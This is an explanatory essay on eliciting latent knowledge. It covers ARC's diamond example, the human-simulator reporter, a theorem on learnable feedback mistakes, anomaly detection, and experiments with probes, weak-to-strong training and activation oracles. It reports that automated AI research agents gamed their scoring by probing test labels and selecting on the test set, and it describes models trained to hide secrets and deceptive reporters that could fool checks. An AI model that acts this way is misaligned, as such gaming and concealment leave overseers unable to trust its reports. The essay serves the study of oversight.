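The main example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owners can't operate the machinery themselves. Like Christiano's AI with cameras, the AI uses one model, the predictor, to predict the footage, and picks the actions whose footage the owners like. One series of actions might trap a thief, while another might let the thief leave with the diamond and put a convincing fake on the pedestal.

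The owners could install more cameras and point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. They would rather ask the AI what happened, since the predictor must have predicted the swap in order to predict the footage of the fake. So the owners add a second output to the network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

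The obvious way to train the reporter is to use easy cases. A weak AI operates the machinery, any tampering is clumsy, and people can label every example with confidence. The owners then hope that the reporter will go on answering correctly when the cases get harder. But two quite different reporters would do equally well in training:

- **The direct translator** answers with what the predictor believes. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that make up the diamond, checks whether they are inside the building, and answers accordingly.
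- **The human simulator** answers with what a person would believe. It takes the predicted footage, works out what someone who watched it would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | It is there |
| The thief takes it in full view | It is gone | It is gone |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | It is gone | It is there |

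The owners can label only the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so the labels can't show which one they have trained.

Any mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake and gets a lower loss. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage. The trainers could penalise an answer only if a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. An AI critic could point out how the person might be wrong, and the trainers could recheck the few examples that influence the result most. With a billion examples, the trainers might need an error rate of about one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues assume flawless labels for the rest of their analysis, and the problem remains even then.

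### Better-informed judges

One way to tell the reporters apart is to find cases where a person watching the footage would be wrong but someone else knows the answer. Christiano and colleagues first consider a trusted operator who runs the machinery and tries to fool a coworker. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. The coworker checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no problem, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator knows what happened and labels the example correctly, so a reporter that imitates the coworker gets it wrong.

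But a reporter could imitate a much more thorough colleague, who checks all hundred. That reporter would match every label the operator could produce, and would fail only when the AI used a weakness no person could have thought of, such as a property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

The owners could try to learn about the transistors, with help from AI. This is what amplification and debate are for, and Christiano and colleagues make generous assumptions about both. They suppose that the AI assistants are safe, do their best to find things out and honestly explain what they find. Their case against relying on these methods has four steps:

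1. The assistants improve people's understanding through something like science, in which people propose ideas, test them and follow the arguments. Every change has to make sense to somebody.
2. The predictor gets its understanding from gradient descent, which keeps changes that reduce the error whether or not anyone could make sense of them.
3. Nothing guarantees that these two processes learn the same things for the same amount of computation. A model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train than a future AlphaFold that only predicts the shape.
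4. If the assistants have to stay within roughly the predictor's budget, the predictor may therefore know things that they can't teach. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person the assistants could produce would then pass every test and still miss some tampering.

The third step is the weak one, because Christiano and colleagues have no proof that science is ever less efficient than gradient descent. They acknowledge that someone might defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can with similar resources, but they didn't see how to show it. Christiano had hoped for something close to this in 2019, when he defined universality and wanted the overseer to need only slightly more computing power than the model.

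The argument also depends on how competitive the safe system has to be. With an unlimited budget, the assistants might eventually teach people everything the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues describe a kind of optimist who can accept all four steps and still favour debate. This optimist thinks developers should train only AI whose work people can follow with help, and use it to make the world more stable or to solve alignment before anyone needs a stronger system. Another kind of optimist expects a reporter trained on easy questions to be honest on hard ones too, which would make the whole problem easy. Neither view is unreasonable, but the first requires everyone else to hold back from training stronger systems, and the second is a prediction about networks that don't exist yet.

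Imitative generalisation was meant to close the gap between science and gradient descent by searching directly for the information that helps people predict best. But that information may not mention diamonds, so the mismatch returns. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating the universe giving people its source code, along with a program that turns the simulation into video. People could predict anything they might see, but would still have to find the diamond in the code. They might do this much faster than they could have discovered the code, and the right match might be obvious once they saw it. But nobody has described how people would recognise the right match in an arbitrary model.

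### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, training might still choose between them by how they work. In the simplest version, gradient descent minimises

error on the questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both reporters make no errors on the training questions, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that always favours the direct translator, and look for a case that defeats each candidate.

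A penalty on size should favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that mapping gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from people's, and the simulator's size depends only on people, so the translator's advantage shrinks.

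Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. They imagine people who can see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and who think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay put. The predictor tracks every cell. To translate, a reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object. If the patterns contain ten times as many cells, this part of the reporter is about ten times as long. A reporter that simulates the people instead needs the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is smaller than the translator once the patterns are large enough.

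Penalizing computing time should favor the translator over the simulator, unless the predictor is enormous. The simulator has to reason from the footage back to its causes, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, collecting the ones that bear on a simple question could take longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the one about size, because some reasoning, such as decrypting a message, is extremely hard to do from scratch, and the translator can reuse the predictor's work. They leave open whether a clever choice of training questions could make honesty the fastest policy.

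**Reliance on the footage.** The predictor computes that the thief has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. The translator can answer at that point, but the simulator needs the predicted footage first. So the trainers could penalize the reporter for all the computation used to produce whatever it reads.

The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then decides whether to steal it. After the rigging, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, even though it may still be stolen. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can tell that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. It would then answer before the thief decides, and be wrong if the thief steals the diamond.

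The simulator needs only footage, so it would work with many predictors, and the trainers could penalise that. The translator would avoid the penalty because it depends on what each of its own predictor's variables means, and would produce nonsense if attached to a different one. But a simulator could also avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and producing nonsense when attached to any other. That takes little memory if the predictor is simple to describe, as it would be if it applied a few laws of physics to a vast number of atoms.

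### Checking the answers against one another

People may be able to tell that two answers are inconsistent even when they can't tell whether either is true. The human simulator handles each situation separately, so comparing its answers across many situations might expose it.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief will take the diamond unless the machinery stops them. Some plans include an odd step, such as reading the same memory location over and over. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera. For these plans, it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the machinery really protecting the diamond. People notice the step but don't understand it, and would put both chances at 1%.

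The predicted footage shows the diamond safe about half the time. Whenever it does, the human simulator has to explain why, as a person would. Since a person would consider tampering and real protection equally likely, the simulator gives each of them about half the credit. Over many plans with the odd step, the two reporters then give these answers:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if unrelated |
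|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 6% |

The two events rarely occur together in the simulator's answers, because either one is enough to explain the footage. That pattern suggests that the reporter is inferring events from what people will see, and the trainers could penalise it.

A more sophisticated bad reporter could anticipate the check and adjust its answers to remove the pattern. This would require finding where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. But a much smaller model might be enough. If people's picture of the world has N variables and the predictor has a trillion times as many, a model with 2N variables could reveal many of the same mistakes with very little computation. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think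 some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

There is also a more general reason for doubt, which comes from logic. Given enough objects, we can assign meanings to the words in any consistent set of sentences that make every sentence true. A huge predictor allows a great many possible meanings, so perfectly consistent answers may still not be about the diamond.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a contest for new proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In its *ELK prize results*, one honourable mention went to a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator sees only the footage and gives the same answers in both worlds, so the trainers reward reporters whose answers differ. But answers can differ for irrelevant reasons.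 A bad reporter could use the position of one atom to choose between two phrasings that people would find equally believable.

Christiano and colleagues also considered what they would do if they were given a powerful AI with little warning. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A bad reporter will most likely say what people would believe, so a reporter that raises an alarm no person would have raised is probably doing something else, and deserves attention even if most of the others disagree. The researchers thought this might well work when the AI's concepts don't match people's, but would almost certainly fail for a large model that did its own learning or planning internally.

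### A theorem about feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gave the problem a formal statement. Its example is an AI that learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Later the AI has to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. It may have learned to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say.

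They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the AI considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time will sometimes be honest but wrong. They also prove that truthfulness and honesty are equivalent for an AI with enough capability and information, because its best guess is always correct. This seems to imply that developers need only reward correct answers.

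But developers can reward only what an evaluator takes to be correct. Let Y be whether the code is correct, E the engineer's verdict and x everything the AI can see. The AI gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches E and 0 if it doesn't. The engineer makes a learnable mistake if the AI's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the code:

most probable value of E given x ≠ most probable value of Y given x

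The first theorem is that if the training contains learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable agent is one that earns the highest possible expected reward in every kind of situation under consideration. "Evaluation simulator" is a more general name for the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

Suppose the AI is 95% sure that a piece of code is faulty, but also knows that the engineer marks code like this as correct 90% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.9 if it answers "correct" and 0.1 if it answers "faulty". To maximize its expected reward, it has to give the answer it believes is false. Random mistakes by the engineer needn't have this effect, because the AI can't predict them.

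The second theorem covers an engineer who makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other code. An agent's goal could be to give the best guess about the code or to match the engineer's verdict. Both goals require the same answers on the training code, so an agent with either goal gets full reward. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce either one. The two goals require opposite answers on the subtle faults.

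The title overstates the second theorem, which proves only that developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent by rewarding behaviour alone. The theorem doesn't estimate how often they would get a dishonest one, and it is close to what Christiano and colleagues had already observed about two reporters with the same loss. The first theorem is stronger because, under its conditions, no amount of further training on the same labels can help.

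Both theorems assume that the AI's model of the world has the same variables as the real one, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the AI is never mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions set aside ontology mismatch, as Friedl and colleagues acknowledge. The first theorem also assumes that an answer affects only the AI's reward, which rules out an AI that influences the engineer. These simplifications mostly make the developers' task easier, so the theorems show that the choice between honesty and simulation would arise even if the AI and its developers thought in the same terms. A mismatch makes the problem worse, because the honest reporter then has to do difficult translation that the simulator can avoid.

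### Methods outside the theorem

The most important assumption in practice is indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define partly by what developers know. A training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Gradient descent surely favours some networks over others, but that doesn't help developers who don't know which ones.

The second theorem does not apply to a method that gives developers a reason to expect the honest agent rather than another agent with equal rewards. The penalties on size, computing time and reliance on the footage are all attempts at this, since they depend on how a reporter works as well as on what it answers. Feedback from tools that examine a network's internal workings is another attempt, which Friedl and colleagues recommend for future research. These methods can still fail, and the counterexamples from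 2021 still apply to the penalties.

Amplification and debate can improve the evaluator, but they still reward answers that the evaluator accepts, so the theorem applies unless the improved evaluator is right about every situation the AI could meet. They can help with the first theorem by removing mistakes that the AI would otherwise learn to exploit. The way of scoring answers that Christiano and colleagues suggested would also help there, since it gives no penalty where people are unsure.

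### Judging the reasons for agreement

ARC's main response to these failures was to ask why a reporter passes a consistency check. Christiano gave Filan the example of a barking dog. People expect a bark to usually mean there is a dog, and a good reporter's answers should follow the same pattern. In the best case, a single weight in the network connects the parts that represent dogs and barks, and the reporter's answers are consistent because of that weight.

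A human simulator's answers agree for another reason. When the footage contains a bark, it looks for a story that a person would find believable, and the story includes a dog. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, the direct translator is consistent because it exposes a structure the predictor already has, while the simulator is consistent because it searches for consistent explanations. They considered three ways to use the difference:

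- Training could prefer reporters whose agreement has a simple reason. The translator's should follow from a few local connections, while the simulator's runs through the footage and back again.
- Training could prefer reasons that concern the predictor over reasons that concern the reporter.
- The trainers could treat agreement as evidence. They would ask how much more likely they would be to find this reason if the reporter had matched the two sets of concepts correctly than if it were an arbitrary reporter. If part of the reporter does nothing but search for consistent stories, that part already explains the agreement, which then says little about honesty.

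They were most excited about this approach, because it would be hard for a bad reporter to cheat. Any strategy for looking consistent would be the reason for the consistency, and would count against the reporter. They also called the approach "pretty vague", since they had no definition of a reason. Christiano told Filan that none of the simple versions quite worked.

### Heuristic arguments and anomalies

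The search for a definition became the research programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC has described it as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network, with formal verification, which proves facts about programs. Proofs about large networks are usually infeasible, so ARC looks for something weaker, which it calls a heuristic argument.

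Mathematicians often use such arguments. The Alignment Research Center cites a paper by Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, on why mathematicians sometimes believe that unproved statements are likely to be true. Twin primes are an example. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If the primality of n and the primality of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². These probabilities add up to infinity over all n, so one should expect infinitely many pairs.

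The estimate treats two facts as independent until somebody points out a connection. One obvious connection here is that n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Taking this into account doubles the estimate, and further connections refine it. An argument of this kind can be wrong, but it explains the result, which a count of known pairs doesn't.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain the behaviour of networks in the same way. One use for such explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection, which the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes as a tool for determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

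In the diamond example, the owners would start with nights when they are sure nobody tampered with anything. On those nights, if the diamond appears in one frame of the predicted footage, it appears in the next. The owners would look for an explanation of this pattern in the predictor, perhaps that some group of variables stays constant and determines what the camera shows. Suppose a new plan also leads to predicted footage with the diamond in every frame, but this time those variables change and the frames agree for some other reason. The old explanation doesn't cover this case, so the owners would reject the plan.

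This method is attractive because nobody has to work out which variables represent the diamond. The owners don't need a translator, since they only have to detect that the usual explanation has failed. But an unusual explanation may be harmless, for example if the owners moved the camera, and too many false alarms would make the method useless. The method also works only if someone can find the usual explanation, and ARC's recent work is mostly about how to do this.

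### Estimates of rare disasters

ARC now treats how often a model will cause a catastrophe as an estimation problem. The obvious method, running the model on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes, doesn't work for ones that happen once in a quintillion cases.

4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of one of ARC's posts, gives an example. A detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, and each holds once in a million cases. To observe all three together, someone would need about 10¹⁸ trials. If they understood the detector well enough to know that the conditions were independent, they could estimate each one from about three million samples and multiply:

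10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

The estimate depends on that understanding. A scheming model could make the three conditions always occur together, in which case the true probability would be one in a million and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that reasons from the structure of the network can estimate it at least as accurately. Because the method may use advice about that structure, the principle implies that a good explanation exists but not how to find it.

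In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reported that methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. He said the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. ARC has since developed fairly general methods that are competitive with sampling on several mathematical problems, and has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. One of its researchers wrote that progress in 2025 was faster than at any time since 2022.

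These results hold for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no knowledge to report or hide. The methods still have to be extended to trained networks, whose weights depend on one another in complicated ways.

Some networks might also behave in a surprising way for no reason that can be stated briefly. ARC has conjectured that this essentially doesn't happen. 4o4 AI's *A computational no coincidence principle* describes the conjecture, which concerns circuits with a property that would be an astonishing coincidence in a random circuit. Under the conjecture, every such circuit has an explanation of manageable length, and a quick check of explanations would reject 99% of random circuits. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, an open problem about whether every true statement of a certain kind has a short proof. ARC chose 99%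 to avoid depending on that. If even this weaker version is false, some models might behave dangerously for reasons that no explanation of reasonable length could capture.

Anomaly detection has become less prominent. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists it as an optional ingredient for alignment. If the other ingredients work, developers could describe a model's algorithms during training, flag deception and train against the flags with manageable overhead.

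In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving the problem or understand much better what made it difficult. Christiano gave a 50% chance that a solution existed for the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem. ARC has since made the idea of a reason much more precise, but it still has no method for training a reporter that it would trust to report whether the diamond is safe. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director plans to spend six months on techniques for finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment, and calls this "an ambitious bet".

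## Experiments on drawing out what models know

While ARC looked for a method that would work even in the worst case, other researchers tried simpler methods on existing language models. Most chose questions with known answers, hid the answers from the method or its supervisor, and later used those answers to measure how much of the model's knowledge the method had drawn out.

### A search for truth without labels

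As a network processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, known as activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a sign of truth in these numbers without using any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns every question into two statements. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to make this sum small over all the questions:

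(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could do that by assigning 0.5 to every text, so the second term penalises a probe that doesn't give one of the two texts a low probability. The researchers also subtract the average activations for each ending, to stop the probe from just detecting the last word. They reasoned that truth satisfies these conditions and few other things in a network do.

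They tested six models on ten public datasets with known answers, but left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. In a test closer to the method's purpose, the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%.

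*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the rules don't single out truth. A probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains the letter z. If the probe answers p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms are zero.

The theorem leaves open whether training would ever find such a probe, so they tried it. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another test each prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. (Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may only have detected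 whether the same word appeared twice.)

They doubt that stricter consistency rules would help. A capable model represents what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs may be consistent, so a probe that looks for consistency could find any of them. If it finds the evaluator's beliefs, it has found the human simulator.

### Right for Alice and wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained most of their probes on correct answers, but only for easy questions in a setting where the model was truthful. They trained 96 versions, one for each pairing of eight models and twelve datasets, to answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and wrongly if it mentions Bob. Bob's errors follow a rule. In addition problems, for example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

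The hardest test was to train a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and apply it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard ones. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. Without the jump in difficulty, it covered 89% of the gap.

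Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output instead. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on everything, even though its supposed advantage was that it could use unlabelled data.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of the anomaly detection that ARC had proposed. The detector learned what a probe's outputs usually look like on Alice's easy questions, and was then tested on telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's. It scored 0.95 on the same scale. It may have been detecting Bob's name, but his name was also in the prompts for the three datasets where training had barely changed the answers, and the detector did clearly worse on those.

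These models were all trained to give the right answer as Alice, which favoured representing that answer in a form that a simple probe can read. A model whose training never rewarded the right answer might not represent it in such a form.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Instead of reading knowledge out with a probe, one can train the whole model to use it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they trained the large model on correct answers as well. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes their measure, the share of the performance gap recovered, as

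(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling here is the large model's performance after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The researchers hoped that the student already knew how to do the task and would use the teacher's labels only to find out which task was wanted, rather than learn the teacher's mistakes. They were partly right. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 taught GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. This rose to nearly 80% with an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for keeping to its own confident predictions when the labels disagree. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. The results were worst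 for reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of several replies people will prefer. The student recovered roughly 10% on this task, which matters most for alignment because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

The study also tested having each model train a slightly stronger one, which is similar to the induction behind amplification. Using models of intermediate size in this way helped in chess, helped only a little on language tasks and did not help with reward modelling.

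Students did copy their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training should end in perfect imitation and recover nothing, which fits the 2026 theorem about learnable mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, performance often rose at first and then fell as training went on. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the share recovered on language tasks, but identifying that moment requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging. But GPT-4 had little reason to learn how small models err, whereas a future model will probably know very well how people err. GPT-4's training text also contained much human work at the level it was supposed to reach, while a superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work in its training text.

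### The automated researchers of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported an attempt to have AI improve on these figures. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, using a teacher model with half a billion weights and a student model with four billion. The task was again to predict which reply people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, at a cost of about $18,000.

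| Year | Task | Method | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Language tasks | Plain training on weak labels | about 50% |
| 2023 | Language tasks | With the confidence term | nearly 80% |
| 2023 | Preferred replies | Plain training on weak labels | about 10% |
| 2026 | Preferred replies | Best method tuned by people | 23% |
| 2026 | Preferred replies | Best method found by AI | 97% |
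| 2026 | Checking mathematics | The same AI-found method | 94% |
| 2026 | Checking code | The same AI-found method | 47% |

The models and datasets differ between the two years, so only the comparison within 2026 is direct, and it shows a very large improvement. But the AI researchers could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each submission received a score computed from the correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this in effect made the test set part of the development process. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies with different random seeds, kept whichever scored best and used it to train the next generation. Some agents worked out correct labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up or, on coding problems, by running the code. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected.

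The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, since the agents hadn't developed the method on those tasks. Their second method recovered 75% of the gap in mathematics but worsened results in code. Another of their top methods did not significantly improve results when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, though they tried only one method and a simple way of scoring replies.

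One method, which recovered 93%, revived contrast-consistent search. It trains a probe without labels, compares the probe's answers with the weak teacher's, and gives more weight in training to the examples where they agree. The probe may well have found the wrong property, but here it is used only as a check on the weak teacher's answers. Mallen and colleagues had pointed out that a method for drawing out knowledge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the other sources, as long as it errs on different questions.

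### Asking one model about another

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers run that model on some text, take an activation v from one of its layers, and add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt:

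h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling makes the addition as large as the activation it is added to. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as "What is the model's goal?" The oracle trained on about a million examples. In some it answered questions about a model's instructions, and in others it classified texts. In the rest it predicted the words just before or after the activations, and the answers for this task can be taken from any text.

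The main test used models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). These models use a piece of knowledge but deny having it, and the experimenters know the secret because they trained it into the models. Some give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. Others follow coded instructions that they never reveal, and on these the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

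Reading a model's internals wasn't always necessary. Cywiński and colleagues' most effective technique was to write the opening of a confession, such as "The secret is", and let the model continue. The oracle did at least as well as the best such method on two of the three kinds of secret. In another test, models learned invented facts about a hundred fictional people, and the oracle saw only the activations for a sentence giving a person's name. It correctly answered about 14% of questions about the person for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models themselves got over 80% right when asked directly, so the oracle missed much of what they knew, although asking directly doesn't help with a model that won't answer.

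Oracles also guess when they lack information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists false details and vague answers among their main faults. It also reports that oracles are hard to test because they can reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as any reader of the text would, which is close to what a human simulator does. Such an oracle would appear to have read the model's thoughts.

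To discourage it, they had another model split a piece of written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half, then gave the oracle activations from only the first half. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree also helps. On the secret words, an oracle that read a single activation was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but that left only a fifth of the cases. Checking for agreement doesn't filter out mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

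Bauer and colleagues expect further progress from natural language autoencoders, which learn to put activations into words without labelled answers. They concede that in many settings people can learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

### Asking for better oversight than the model had

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) leaves the flawed feedback uncorrected and tells the model how good that feedback is. Every training example includes a description of the evaluator that gave the feedback. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training examples.

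In one experiment, a user answers a one-digit addition problem and the model says whether the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model earns 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s represents how easily the evaluator is swayed. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt gave its value. In the test, the label gave s as 0. Models trained without the label accepted 47.9% of wrong answers, while those trained with it accepted 21.6% on average. Six of the nine training runs learned to use the label, and the other three kept agreeing with the user.

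The game's rules explain much of this. If s was spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as correcting it, so a model without labels had no reason to favour either. A model with labels could learn that correcting the answer earned more points whenever s was below 1. It had therefore been trained to be honest with fairly strict evaluators before it encountered the strictest one.

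The other experiment required the model to generalize further. The researchers trained it on political articles labelled by slant, two progressive and two conservative, and then asked for unbiased ones. It handled opposing requests even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels. The figure was 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the damage. An AI judge from the same family as the model that wrote the articles graded the responses, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect.

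They connect the method with latent knowledge, hoping that a model has some idea of an ideal evaluator and will answer accordingly. But no training example shows what satisfies an evaluator who can't be fooled. A model guarding the diamond could take "ideal evaluator" to mean a very thorough person, who might still miss that the diamond had been swapped.

### When a model's statements match its choices

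In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) examined whether it makes sense to say that a model believes something, and whether the model will state the belief when asked. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave the model 16 separate prompts. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. Many of the decisions and bets were equivalent. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above a third.

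They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision the assumption is

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and α and β are fixed for each prompt, with β positive. The stronger the belief, the more likely the model is to say yes. To test this they hid some of the answers and predicted them from the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95% of pairs in the right order, where chance would be 50%.

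For the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other answers. For example, suppose the inferred belief ordered 90% of pairs correctly and the single probability ordered 87%. Since chance is 50%, the single probability would achieve 37/40, or 92.5%, of the inferred belief's performance. Weaker models were far less consistent, and often required a higher probability before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet.

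This is encouraging because it suggests that capable models state the belief they act on when they have no reason to do otherwise. The main measure compares a model's statements with its choices, not with the correct answers, so researchers could also apply it to questions that nobody can answer.

The method also can't expose a model that has a reason to mislead, because such a model could make all 16 answers fit one false story. It could put the chance that the diamond is safe at 95%, advise against a search and bet on the diamond, and the fitted z would then match the false story. A human simulator would produce the same pattern without any plan to deceive. Smolin and Wilder gave the models no reason to mislead. Even in the werewolf game, the model judged the other players from the position of someone who wasn't the werewolf. They also tested only single decisions, whereas a deceptive model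 might reveal its deception, or cause harm, over a long series of actions.

The models' beliefs also changed as they reasoned. When two of the models wrote out several lines of reasoning about the same case, about half the variation in their stated probabilities came from which line they had followed. Asking a fresh copy of a model therefore does not reliably show what the copy that acted believed.

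### The problem of testing without known answers

Mallen and colleagues say they didn't use questions that experts find hard because that would have left them with nothing to measure progress against. Researchers therefore test on questions that experts can answer and give the method only the help of someone who knows less. This reproduces the supervisor's ignorance but leaves out other parts of the problem. The model's concepts can't differ too much from people's, because somebody has already put the answer into words. None of these tests includes a question about, for example, a weakness in a camera's transistors that no person has thought of.

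Researchers also use known answers to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half the language tasks. Anthropic's agents checked theirs continually. If nobody knows the answers and ten methods disagree, a developer is in the same position as the owners of the diamond, and can only pick the method that does best on questions people can check.

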